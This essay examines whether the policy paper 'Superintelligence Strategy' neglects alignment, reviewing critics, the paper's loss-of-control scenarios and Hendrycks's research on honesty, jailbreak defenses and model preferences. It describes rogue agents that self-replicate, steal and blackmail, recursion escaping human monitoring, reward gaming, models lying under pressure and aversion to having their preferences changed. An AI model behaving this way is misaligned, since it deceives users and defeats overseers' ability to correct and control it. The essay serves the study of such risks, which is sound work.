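# Does "Superintelligence Strategy" neglect AI alignment in favor of deterrence and competitiveness?

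## The paper's three pillars and what Mowshowitz objected to

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper about how governments should handle AI that far exceeds human ability. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it in March 2025, along with a Time op-ed summarizing it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The three men treat advanced AI as a national security issue and base much of their plan on how states have handled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

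Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries a good deal about human extinction, reviewed the paper in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). His review is milder than the objection some readers associate with him, which is that the plan concentrates on rivalry between states and gives little weight to the possibility that nobody will control a superintelligent system, whichever country builds it. One passage in the review suggests the opposite.

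Four terms recur in the dispute. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, describes superintelligence as AI systems that "vastly exceed human capabilities across nearly all cognitive tasks". Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its designers or society intend. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer meaningfully direct or stop AI systems, even if they remain nominally in charge. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation, which then designs the one after it. Most earlier writers called this recursive self-improvement.

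### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The case for deterrence is that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's security if it loses control, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) explains. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they also have the means: covert operations that spoil a training run, cyberattacks, and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. A state that bids for dominance through AI should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the nuclear age.

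The prospect of what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over all other states, would tempt a state to try. Hendrycks concedes that this would probably require a way around nuclear deterrence, which would be hard to achieve. He thinks AI-designed weapons might make it possible, and that rivals will not wait to find out whether they do.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that something like MAIM already exists and that governments should make it more stable. It recommends that states agree on an escalation ladder, a known sequence of responses from mild to severe, and that they put data centers far from cities so that an attack on one would not kill large numbers of people. It also recommends that states open their projects to some inspection, perhaps by AI systems that read a rival's code and report only whether it complies with an agreement.

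Threats of this kind work on governments, which have something to lose, but do little against terrorists. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore also proposes nonproliferation, which has three parts. The first, compute security, means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them, using ownership records, physical inspections and firmware that reports a chip's location. The second, information security, means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. Hendrycks wants companies to aim at keeping out terrorists and disloyal insiders, since keeping out a determined superpower would be far harder and in his view matters less. That target also suits the deterrence pillar, because a rival state that can still penetrate a project can still sabotage it.

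AI security, the remaining part of nonproliferation, covers safeguards in the models themselves, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares these safeguards to the screening DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for known pathogens. It also puts its proposals for keeping control of AI under this heading, in section 5.3.2. This is an odd place for them, and a reader who looks only at the names of the three pillars could easily conclude that the paper has no plan for control.

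Competitiveness is the most conventional pillar. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States make more advanced AI chips at home, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. It also recommends adopting drones and other AI-enabled weapons, carefully integrating AI into military command, and making immigration easier for AI scientists. The paper proposes a legal framework under which AI agents would owe reasonable care to the public and to the person they act for, and would have a duty not to lie. For political stability, it suggests using AI to improve officials' decisions and easing the disruption from automation.

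Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this package, which they call a multipolar strategy, as the best of four options. They reject a hands-off strategy, with no rules on AI, as neither credible nor coherent from a national security standpoint. A moratorium would halt development, either at once or when hazardous capabilities such as hacking appear. They call a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan", chiefly because states could not reliably verify that others had stopped. Under the monopoly strategy, one country would race to build superintelligence first, perhaps through a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks argues that rivals would easily find the data centers and attack them. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, many others would not get a security clearance, and the cost of securing everything against a superpower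 would slow the project.

### Mowshowitz on control

Mowshowitz had reason to complain if he thought "Superintelligence Strategy" neglected the danger. Early in his review he tells readers who doubt that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence that they are "very wrong". Yet he calls the section on loss of control "excellent given its brevity". He discusses its three topics without disputing any of them: people handing decisions to AI because those who refuse fall behind, AI agents that spread across the internet, and intelligence recursion. He adds two further worries, that companies as well as states have a motive to gamble on a recursion and that some people would welcome a loss of control.

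Elsewhere in his review, Mowshowitz responds to a chart in "Superintelligence Strategy" that separates "tame" technical problems, which people can likely solve, from "wicked" problems, which have no final solution and need continual management. The chart classes research into methods that make current AIs follow instructions as tame. Mowshowitz answers that such research is under way but that "we should likely be investing 10x more", and that the current methods will not scale to superintelligence. He considers it good news that people largely know this.

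The "we" in that remark is the world at large, so Mowshowitz is not complaining that "Superintelligence Strategy" should have given alignment ten times the space. In his notes on the other tame problems, he likewise grumbles that people are not doing very well even on these, which he considers likely solvable but not easy. He writes that nobody has built a system that users cannot jailbreak, unless it is too crippled to be useful, and that nobody has added location tracking to AI chips, though somebody presumably could. His view is close to the paper's. "Superintelligence Strategy" puts instruction-following for *current* systems on the tame side of its chart, which implies that the harder work lies elsewhere.

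Mowshowitz's most direct criticism on this subject is of Section 5.3.2. He is "not impressed" by its proposals because he doubts that they would be sufficient. In the same sentence, he adds that good answers would be a case for moving forward and not for a solution like MAIM. He seems to see MAIM as a way of holding off superintelligence until people are ready for it, and there would be less reason to hold off if someone already knew how to control such a system. Weak answers on control therefore make deterrence look more necessary, which is nearly the reverse of the charge that deterrence has pushed alignment aside.

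That reasoning overlooks a second motive for deterrence. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would also want to sabotage a superintelligence that its builders controlled perfectly, because that control would give them a strategic monopoly. Solving alignment would therefore remove only one of the two motives. Mowshowitz doesn't address this in his one sentence on the matter.

Two of Mowshowitz's smaller criticisms also bear on control. He is not yet convinced that developers can make safeguards inside a model as resistant to manipulation as "Superintelligence Strategy" claims. In the discussion of law, he notes that the paper doesn't explain what should happen when an AI agent is loose and beyond human control, other than encouraging other AIs not to do business with it. This is the closest he comes to accusing the paper of leaving out the problem of control, and it is one item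 in a list of legal gaps that includes who pays for harm and whether an agent can sign a contract.

Mowshowitz finds the competitiveness section "somewhat tacked on" and notes that "Superintelligence Strategy" tells readers they can skip it. He considers most of its military and economic suggestions uncontroversial. He probably doesn't think the paper sacrifices alignment for competitiveness, since he treats the competitiveness section as an afterthought.

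Most of Mowshowitz's skepticism is about whether MAIM would work as deterrence, which has no bearing on whether alignment should have come first. For the threat to work, he argues, every major power must believe that superintelligence is coming, that at least one rival believes it too, that this rival would act to stop an attempt, and that the action would either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that every power will believe all this. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it gambled, correctly, that nobody would do enough to prevent it, and a nuclear bomb is a much clearer thing to object to than a training run that may or may not be close to superintelligence. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, since developers keep backups, and human saboteurs will probably achieve less as AIs take over more of the work and the error checking. He thinks one of the main ways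 MAIM could fail is that the threat is real but nobody believes it. Even so, he calls the proposal "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold, and thinks it important to have the option in reserve.

His weekly roundups from the same month contain no stronger objection. In *AI #106* (2025), Mowshowitz gives the paper one line, describing it as "various other ways to tell people Not So Fast". A week later, in *AI #107* (2025), he defends it against Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the software company Replit, who had called its chip controls a demand for "a global totalitarian surveillance state". Mowshowitz replies that governments already control exports of restricted goods in this way. In the same issue, he disagrees with Hendrycks about a separate safety matter. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had urged laboratories to keep their models' written reasoning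 legible and faithful. Hendrycks despaired that anyone would give up speed to do so, and Mowshowitz is less sure that he is right.

Mowshowitz thinks that "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the danger well and briefly, but that its remedies would not be enough and its deterrence scheme rests on doubtful assumptions. He does not accuse the paper of sidelining alignment in his review.

### The stronger objection

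Other readers did go further, and their version deserves a test whoever holds it. It combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote too little about losing control of AI.
- The remedies they propose for it are inadequate.
- Their strategy puts deterrence in the place that belongs to alignment.

The complaint about coverage appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. One commenter thought "Superintelligence Strategy" focused on terrorists at the expense of extinction because it was written for the security establishment. Readers can check this against the text, but counting pages isn't enough, because a short passage on loss of control could still be central to the argument. The case for deterrence also begins with a division that gives loss of control a role outside its own section.

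Mowshowitz considers the paper's remedies inadequate. But if nobody yet has methods that would control a superintelligence, as he believes, then every honest paper on the subject will offer inadequate ones. The criticism becomes serious if "Superintelligence Strategy" passed over better methods or presented its own as sufficient.

A LessWrong post titled *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom* objects that the paper prefers threats to diplomacy, a complaint that is easy to confuse with the claim about priorities. Its writer describes the paper's methods of enforcing MAIM, which range from espionage to attacks on power plants, as a "Hot War" and asks why the paper dismisses a negotiated pause. The post cites the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The writer says that estimates of 5 to 20 percent are more common for AI,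 so by Compton's standard the time to stop has already passed. But neither a treaty nor sabotage is a method of alignment, and a government could fund alignment research generously while preferring either one.

Another LessWrong commenter made the claim about alignment much more directly, admiring the paper as geopolitical thinking but rejecting its premises. The commenter argued that superintelligence will end human rule whoever builds it, so an AI will win any race between China and the United States. Even a standoff in which each side can destroy the other's AI infrastructure will not last, in the commenter's view, because an AI will eventually take over. The commenter saw no alternative to solving "superalignment", meaning making a superintelligent AI that remains ethical and friendly to humans even when it acts fully on its own, and said researchers should do that work in public so that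 every laboratory can use it.

This version of the objection would still apply if the paper had discussed loss of control at much greater length, because it concerns the strategy's ultimate purpose. If the commenter is right, deterrence can at best delay the outcome, which only alignment can change. But delay may be very valuable while superalignment remains unsolved, and the commenter offers no way to keep governments and companies from building superintelligence before then.

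## What the paper says about losing control of AI

### How much space control gets

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives control of AI about as much space as deterrence, judging by its table of contents. Of roughly thirty pages, about two cover how people might lose control of AI (section 3.3) and another two cover what to do about it (section 5.3.2). The chapter on MAIM, the paper's deterrence proposal, also takes about four pages.

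Section 3.3 runs about two and a half pages, or roughly 1,500 words. The table of contents is a crude guide to length because it gives only the page on which each section starts. The MAIM chapter has less text than its page count suggests because it includes two large diagrams. One of them, which is partly about control, traces what could follow if the United States launched a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The branches in which the leading country fails to control an intelligence recursion end in "omnicide", the death of everyone.

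The complaint that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote too little about control is therefore wrong about the full paper, but it is much more justified for the short versions, which are all that many busy officials will read.

The executive summary, about 600 words long, mentions loss of control in one sentence, as one of the two motives for sabotage. It describes AI security only as a way to "detect and prevent malicious use", omitting the half of the AI security section that deals with control. It mentions only two of the paper's remedies for loss of control, the legal framework for AI agents and a call for care in military command.

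*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Time op-ed that accompanied the paper, gives the risk of losing control half a sentence. It argues that if China came close to superintelligence first, American security would be in danger "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control". This clause is meant to show that the case for sabotage doesn't depend on control. The passage on nonproliferation is entirely about chips and the one on competitiveness is about supply chains, so the op-ed leaves out all of the paper's remedies for loss of control. The word "alignment" appears once, in "the right alignment of deterrence, nonproliferation, and competitiveness measures".

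Other summaries by people close to the paper follow the same pattern. The Center for AI Safety newsletter mentions loss of control as a motive for sabotage, but it too reduces AI security to malicious use, although it advises policy professionals to read the full version. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* names the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems as one of the paper's subjects but doesn't return to it when listing the three pillars.

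Hendrycks also presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025). He reprinted the executive summary and highlighted four arguments that he thought might interest the site's readers. They concern security against terrorists, chip tracking, AI-designed superweapons and the case against a Manhattan Project. None is about how to control an AI. He may reasonably have assumed that these readers already knew that material and needed the geopolitics. But the person who promoted the post to the site's curated list specifically praised a passage that Hendrycks had not highlighted, on controlling a recursion.

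### Three routes to losing control

Section 3.3 starts with how competition gradually erodes human control. A company that lets AI make decisions moves faster than one that waits for human managers, so its competitors copy it or lose business. Keeping up then requires more AI, and the systems progress from writing emails to supervising departments and managing supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually, switching the systems off would wreck the economy, much as shutting down the power grid would. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would lose to one that has it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasize that each step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

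This is an alignment problem only in a loose sense, because every AI in the scenario could do exactly what its owner wants and people would still end up without meaningful control. This scenario is probably the paper's best support for its claim that technical work on AI systems cannot be the whole answer.

One person could cause a much faster loss of control by unleashing an AI agent. Somebody once instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask what a far more capable agent might do if told to "survive and spread". It could copy itself to scattered data centers, steal money online as North Korea has done, and blackmail people who got in its way. In a worse case, it could use hacked humanoid robots to spread biological weapons, then slowly rebuild the world's infrastructure under its own control. They call this a "simplified baseline"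 and think other plans could work faster and depend less on robots. They don't estimate how likely any of it is. Here too, the AI is doing roughly what somebody told it to do, so part of the remedy is to keep such systems away from people who would give those instructions.

The remaining route, which the paper discusses at greatest length, is an intelligence recursion. Suppose a company builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies. In theory, they would do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that progress would speed up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. If the process continued without leveling off, it could produce systems that people could no more contain than three-year-olds could contain an adult.

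The strongest statement about control in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that if people start a "full-throttle" recursion with the best existing safeguards in place, "losing control is highly likely and the default". It gives two reasons. A recursion starts from current models, whose safeguards are only partly reliable. And nobody can rehearse the later stages, because a large-scale test would be as dangerous as the real thing. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trying it, watching it fail and fixing it, but after a failure here there might be no chance to fix it.

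Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer no calculation to support "highly likely". They note that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all regard an intelligence explosion as a credible risk that could end in human extinction, but a credible risk may still be improbable. The paper gives no argument that would persuade a reader who expects progress to level off after a few rounds, or who thinks better safeguards will arrive in time. Even so, the "highly likely" claim shows that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not overlook the danger of losing control.

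States might start a recursion anyway. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials who feared falling behind could accept a double-digit chance of losing control. The total risk would be higher if several states did this. For example, if two states each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 percent.

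"Superintelligence Strategy" cites Compton's limit of three in a million, which he gave Robert Oppenheimer when scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the world's tolerance for risk to stay near that level, so the LessWrong post that used Compton's figure against the paper was applying a standard they endorse. If loss of control is "highly likely" in a full-throttle recursion, the risk is more than a hundred thousand times Compton's limit, and by their own standard nobody should start one with anything like current safeguards.

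None of the three routes begins with the worry, familiar in alignment research, that a developer will train a powerful system for ordinary use, with good intentions, and the system will turn out to have goals of its own. Instead, control erodes through many voluntary decisions, someone unleashes an agent, or, in the paper's example of an accident, a recursion gets out of hand. Misaligned goals could play a part in any of these, but the paper doesn't explain how they might arise in a single system or how a developer would notice them, which is where much alignment research begins.

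### The remedies and their limits

In Section 5.3.2, "Superintelligence Strategy" does propose ways to shape how a single AI system behaves. One is output control, which means training a model or filtering its outputs so that they are acceptable, as when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Its weakness is that developers can check only the situations they think to test, and a model that behaves well in those may behave differently in others.

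Representation control changes the patterns of numerical activity through which an AI system processes a request. Researchers can sometimes find the pattern that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen or weaken it. In principle this addresses the cause of bad behavior, but the results were modest when the paper came out. The issue of the Center for AI Safety newsletter that introduced the strategy also reported a test of 30 leading models under pressure to lie. Changing the models' internal representations had "moderate success" in making them more honest, but no method the researchers tried stopped the lying entirely.

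A developer who can shape a model's values still has to decide what they should be. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests taking them from a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the wider public. This would be fairer than letting a company's staff decide, and it would give the result some political legitimacy. But it doesn't address the worry of people like Mowshowitz, who doubts that current methods will work on a superintelligence at all. Even if an assembly agreed on an excellent set of values, engineers might be unable to instill them, or to make sure that an AI passes them on to the successor it designs.

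"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes containing a recursion through boxing, which means confining AIs to an isolated computing environment, and monitoring, which means watching what they do so that people can step in. Both would be sensible precautions, but they are weakest in a fast recursion, the case the paper treats as most dangerous, because it might, according to the paper, "accelerate beyond human comprehension and oversight". People can't usefully monitor what they don't understand. They could have other AIs do the monitoring, but then they would need to trust those AIs. Boxing is also difficult because AIs doing research are useful only if their results leave the box, and people would have to judge whether those results were safe to use.

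Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't claim that these measures are enough. Their warning about a full-throttle recursion applies even with the best existing technical safeguards. They write that if humanity later chooses to attempt a recursion, it should do so in "a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight", and not under heavy competitive pressure. This is good advice, but most of the difficulty is in the preparation, and the paper gives no test that a government could use to decide when it was complete. Compton's threshold is of little help when nobody knows how to calculate the risk.

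Critics are right that the remedies in "Superintelligence Strategy" are inadequate. The paper largely concedes this, and it would be unfair to call it overconfident. A more serious criticism is that it explains why existing methods would probably fail but doesn't set out how to develop better ones.

Section 6.3 takes a legal approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. An agent would have a duty not to lie. It would also owe the public roughly the care that the law expects of a sensible person in the same position, and owe the person it represents something closer to what a lawyer or financial adviser owes a client. As Mowshowitz notes, the paper would leave the rest to the market and puts off the question of whether AIs should have rights.

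In a Lawfare podcast later that month, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks described what tort law, which lets people sue over harm, might accomplish. A company might deny responsibility when a customer told its agent to harass or hack somebody, even though the company built the agent and ran it on its own servers. Tort law would push the company to watch its agents more carefully. It would also raise costs, which companies might insure against. Hendrycks thinks economic stability is worth those costs.

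These duties would help with ordinary harm from agents that still have an owner, and they might slow the erosion of control by giving companies a reason to keep people involved. But they specify how an AI should behave without explaining how to make it behave that way. The honesty test in the newsletter suggests that it is hard to build a model that complies with a duty not to lie. And once an agent is beyond anyone's control, suing its former owner would not restore that control.

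### Where alignment fits in the strategy

The technical proposals are modest partly by design. In their chart of tame and wicked problems, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe AI risk as "not primarily a technical challenge", and they treat controlling a recursion as a wicked problem. They compare it to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, and they reject the idea that AI researchers could solve it once and for all. New problems will keep appearing as the systems change, so control has to be a continuing process, as it is in modern safety engineering.

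"Superintelligence Strategy" disagrees with people who want alignment solved before anyone builds superintelligence. If the problem changes with each generation of AI, a solution for one generation may fail for the next, and waiting for a final answer means waiting forever. This argument has some merit. Companies, armies and governments all need constant supervision because no founding document has ever made one permanently trustworthy.

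But the comparison has a weakness, because an institution survives its mistakes and can learn from them, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that with a recursion "there may be only one chance to get this right". Continual correction is a poor fit for a problem in which the first serious error could be final. They could reply that people should therefore move slowly enough to catch errors while they are small, which is consistent with their advice on a controlled environment. Even then, somebody has to know how to detect and correct errors, so plenty of technical work remains even if the problem is "not primarily" technical.

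Another chart near the end of the paper assigns each route to a pillar. Deterrence deals with recursion, because states that expect sabotage will hesitate to start it. Nonproliferation deals with unleashed agents by keeping powerful chips and models away from people who might let an agent loose. Competitiveness deals with the erosion of control.

The pairing of erosion with competitiveness is the hardest to accept. The competitiveness pillar includes measures that might help, such as the legal duties for agents and a recommendation to integrate AI carefully into military command. But Superintelligence Strategy also urges states to adopt AI because their strength will depend on it. According to Section 3.3, this pressure to adopt AI causes erosion, so much of the pillar would speed up the process it is supposed to restrain. A government could try to adopt AI quickly while reserving certain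 decisions for people, but by the paper's account this would be difficult, because a rival that reserved fewer decisions would have the advantage.

Each pillar in this chart deals with a control problem, so a defender of the paper can argue that control was never an afterthought and that anyone who looks only for a chapter called "alignment" will miss most of what the paper does about the subject. A critic can reply that every answer on the chart is a policy for states, companies or markets. Sabotage may stop a rival from training a dangerous system, and chip controls may keep one from a terrorist, but neither makes any system safer to run. Both readings are accurate, because the defender is talking about the risk of losing control and the critic about alignment, which is one way of reducing that risk.

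A request for research would have satisfied the critic, but *Superintelligence Strategy* asks for no alignment research budget and no program to develop better methods of control. The revision of 14 April 2025, five weeks after the first submission, did not add a fourth pillar. Hendrycks does call for other technical work. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he writes that tools for verifying what is happening inside a rival's AI project are "worth aggressively pursuing". Those tools would support deterrence and perhaps treaties, but there is no comparable appeal for tools that would keep an AI under control.

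Hendrycks's remarks on the podcast help explain the omission. He told Frazier and colleagues that people fixate on "performative safety things", such as companies putting out more safety research and blog posts, which "don't actually make much of a difference". He thinks competition largely determines what AI companies do, that they spend most of their effort raising money for more computing power, and that public pressure might at best get them to spend 1 percent more of their budgets on safety. He expects most of the reduction in risk to come from relations between the United States, China and Russia. He still takes the danger seriously, and in the same conversation he put the chance of a catastrophe or an extremely bad outcome at about 50 percent, down from about 80 percent some years earlier.

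His argument explains why it may be futile to press companies for more safety research, but not why a paper addressed to governments doesn't call on them to fund it. Governments fund a good deal of research that companies have little incentive to do. If competition prevents AI companies from spending much on safety, governments have a reason to make up the difference.

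## Hendrycks's other work on AI safety

Hendrycks has published research on aligning AI with human values since 2020, so it would be strange to accuse him of ignoring the subject. But his record is a weaker defense of *Superintelligence Strategy*, because whether the document neglects alignment depends on what he and his two co-authors told governments to do. Officials who follow the strategy will act on its text, and most of them will never read his technical papers.

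### His early research agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness means building systems that withstand attacks and rare events, and monitoring means spotting hazards such as hidden capabilities. Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the wider setting, for instance by patching insecure software. The paper describes alignment as building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values".

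Hendrycks and colleagues broke alignment into problems that a researcher could start on. People struggle to write down what they value, even a well-stated goal can be hard to pursue, and any measurable stand-in for the goal can be gamed. In one boat-racing game, an AI scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. They also warned that an AI trained to win human approval might learn to deceive its judges simply because deception works, and that aims such as self-preservation could emerge without anyone intending them. Hendrycks had therefore already considered this worry when *Superintelligence Strategy* left it out of its three routes to losing control.

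Hendrycks was already considering competition in the 2021 agenda, which cites Boeing's rush to release the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. At the time, he proposed more research as the answer, reasoning that a strong safety community would make safe systems cheaper to build and so reduce the pressure on companies to take shortcuts.

By 2023, Hendrycks was giving competition a larger role in his work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page, his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, because selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. This can happen even if nobody wants a selfish AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" explains the erosion of control in much the same way.

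*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists rogue AIs as one of four categories of danger, along with malicious use, AI races and organizational failures. In the same year, the Center for AI Safety issued its Statement on AI Risk, which Hendrycks signed. According to the web profile *Lessons from Dan Hendrycks*, the statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His signature is good evidence that he took that risk seriously, but the statement recommends no particular remedy, so we can infer little from it about his view of alignment research.

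### Methods for controlling a model

Hendrycks also helped develop the representation control that "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends, in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The team gave a chat model the same material twice, instructing it to be honest once and dishonest once, and recorded its internal activity each time. They subtracted one record from the other and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the direction in which the differences varied most. Researchers can use that direction to gauge honesty while the model writes. Adding it to the model's activity also makes honest answers more likely, and subtracting it can make the model lie.

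The gauge distinguished the two instructions in more than 90 percent of new examples. To test control, Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Their best method raised accuracy from 31.0 to 47.9 percent in one Llama 2 model and from 35.9 to 54.0 percent in a larger one, but it needed more than three times the usual computing power to run. A version that needs less computing power and builds the change into the model achieved 42.3 and 47.5 percent. In text adventure games, this version also cut scores for power-seeking and immorality by 4 to 7 percent with little effect on the models' success.

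These gains are real but limited, and the gauges can mislead. A gauge for immorality gave a high reading at the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage, and Zou and colleagues concluded that it may not reliably track intent. A developer who trusted it could wrongly conclude that a model is planning harm when it is only mentioning violence.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to defend against jailbreaks. They retrained a model until its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembled its original activity, while penalizing any change on ordinary text. A user might still trick the model into starting a harmful answer, but its processing would break down before it could finish. Across nine kinds of attack and a set of plain harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent for Llama-3-8B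 and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent for Mistral-7B. The models' scores on tests of general ability barely changed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) retested the method and found that its robustness may be overestimated.

Circuit breakers also require developers to supply examples of the outputs they want to prevent. That is feasible for a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon, but much less feasible for a superintelligence whose harmful plans might not resemble any of the examples.

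The closest of these papers to the traditional alignment problem came out three weeks before "Superintelligence Strategy". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, again including Hendrycks, asked whether AI models have consistent preferences. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They put each question in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first. Then they looked for a set of utilities, numbers expressing how much a model favors each outcome, that would predict its choices:

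$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model picks outcome *A* over outcome *B*. Each outcome has an average utility, *m*, and a variance, *v*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

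Larger models were more predictable. The largest preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* less than 1 percent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist correction, and they found that larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

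They then tried a citizens' assembly as a corrective, which "Superintelligence Strategy" also suggests. An AI model simulated the citizens using profiles from US census data, and the researchers trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on test questions. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved one small model, no actual citizens and only A-or-B questions. A model could learn to give the assembly's answers without acting on them during a long task.

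MASK, the honesty test that the Center for AI Safety announced alongside the strategy, has the same lead institution and many of the same researchers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by first asking a model a neutral question to establish what it treats as true, then pressuring it to contradict that answer. A model that is sincerely mistaken therefore doesn't count as lying. The newsletter that introduced *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that none of the 30 models stayed honest in more than half of cases. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

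MASK contains more than 1,500 examples, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses it. In some, private instructions encourage the model to give a user a false story. A low score may therefore partly reflect obedience to whoever wrote the instructions. That is still a problem for the user, but a different one from an AI lying for its own purposes.

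### The alignment research he distrusts

Hendrycks is also skeptical of a good deal of what other people call alignment research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, with Hendrycks as a co-author, asked whether popular safety tests measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of several dozen models. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

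| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

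For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A company could therefore raise its scores on several "safety" tests just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative correlations are more worrying in another way, because more capable models tended to do worse on those tests.

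This finding complicates the results from *Representation Engineering*, which relied heavily on TruthfulQA, but doesn't refute them. A comparison between different models can mostly reflect how much they know, whereas Zou and colleagues changed the behavior of a single model without training it on more facts. Still, TruthfulQA alone can't show that the model became more honest rather than just better at choosing correct answers, a gap MASK is meant to fill.

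The argument is weaker for scalable oversight, research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers in that field often use GPQA, a test whose scores correlate with general ability, and Ren and colleagues conclude that many of the field's methods are repackaged ways of improving that ability. But the correlation shows only that GPQA is a poor measure of oversight. If people can't control a superintelligence without checking its work, they need this research even if it also makes AI more useful. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless says it won't pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities.

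This may help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't ask governments for an alignment budget. Hendrycks had reason to fear that much of the money would pay for making AI more capable, labeled as alignment work. That is a guess about his motives, and such a fear would better justify a narrower request than no request. Governments could have funded work on problems that his own research had found scale doesn't fix, including sycophancy and lying under pressure.

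### Why he turned to national security

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in an interview that he published the strategy when he did partly because reasoning models were improving quickly, especially at software engineering and science. The race between the United States and China had also become much closer, so he no longer thought an American Manhattan Project could rely on a substantial lead. He expected more officials to take AI seriously before long and wanted "at least something lying around" for them to use.

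Hendrycks was already worried about military competition over AI before "Superintelligence Strategy" was published. In a TIME profile from about 2023, he called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction" and said he was more afraid of an arms race between militaries. He estimated an 80 percent chance that such a race would kill all or most of humanity.

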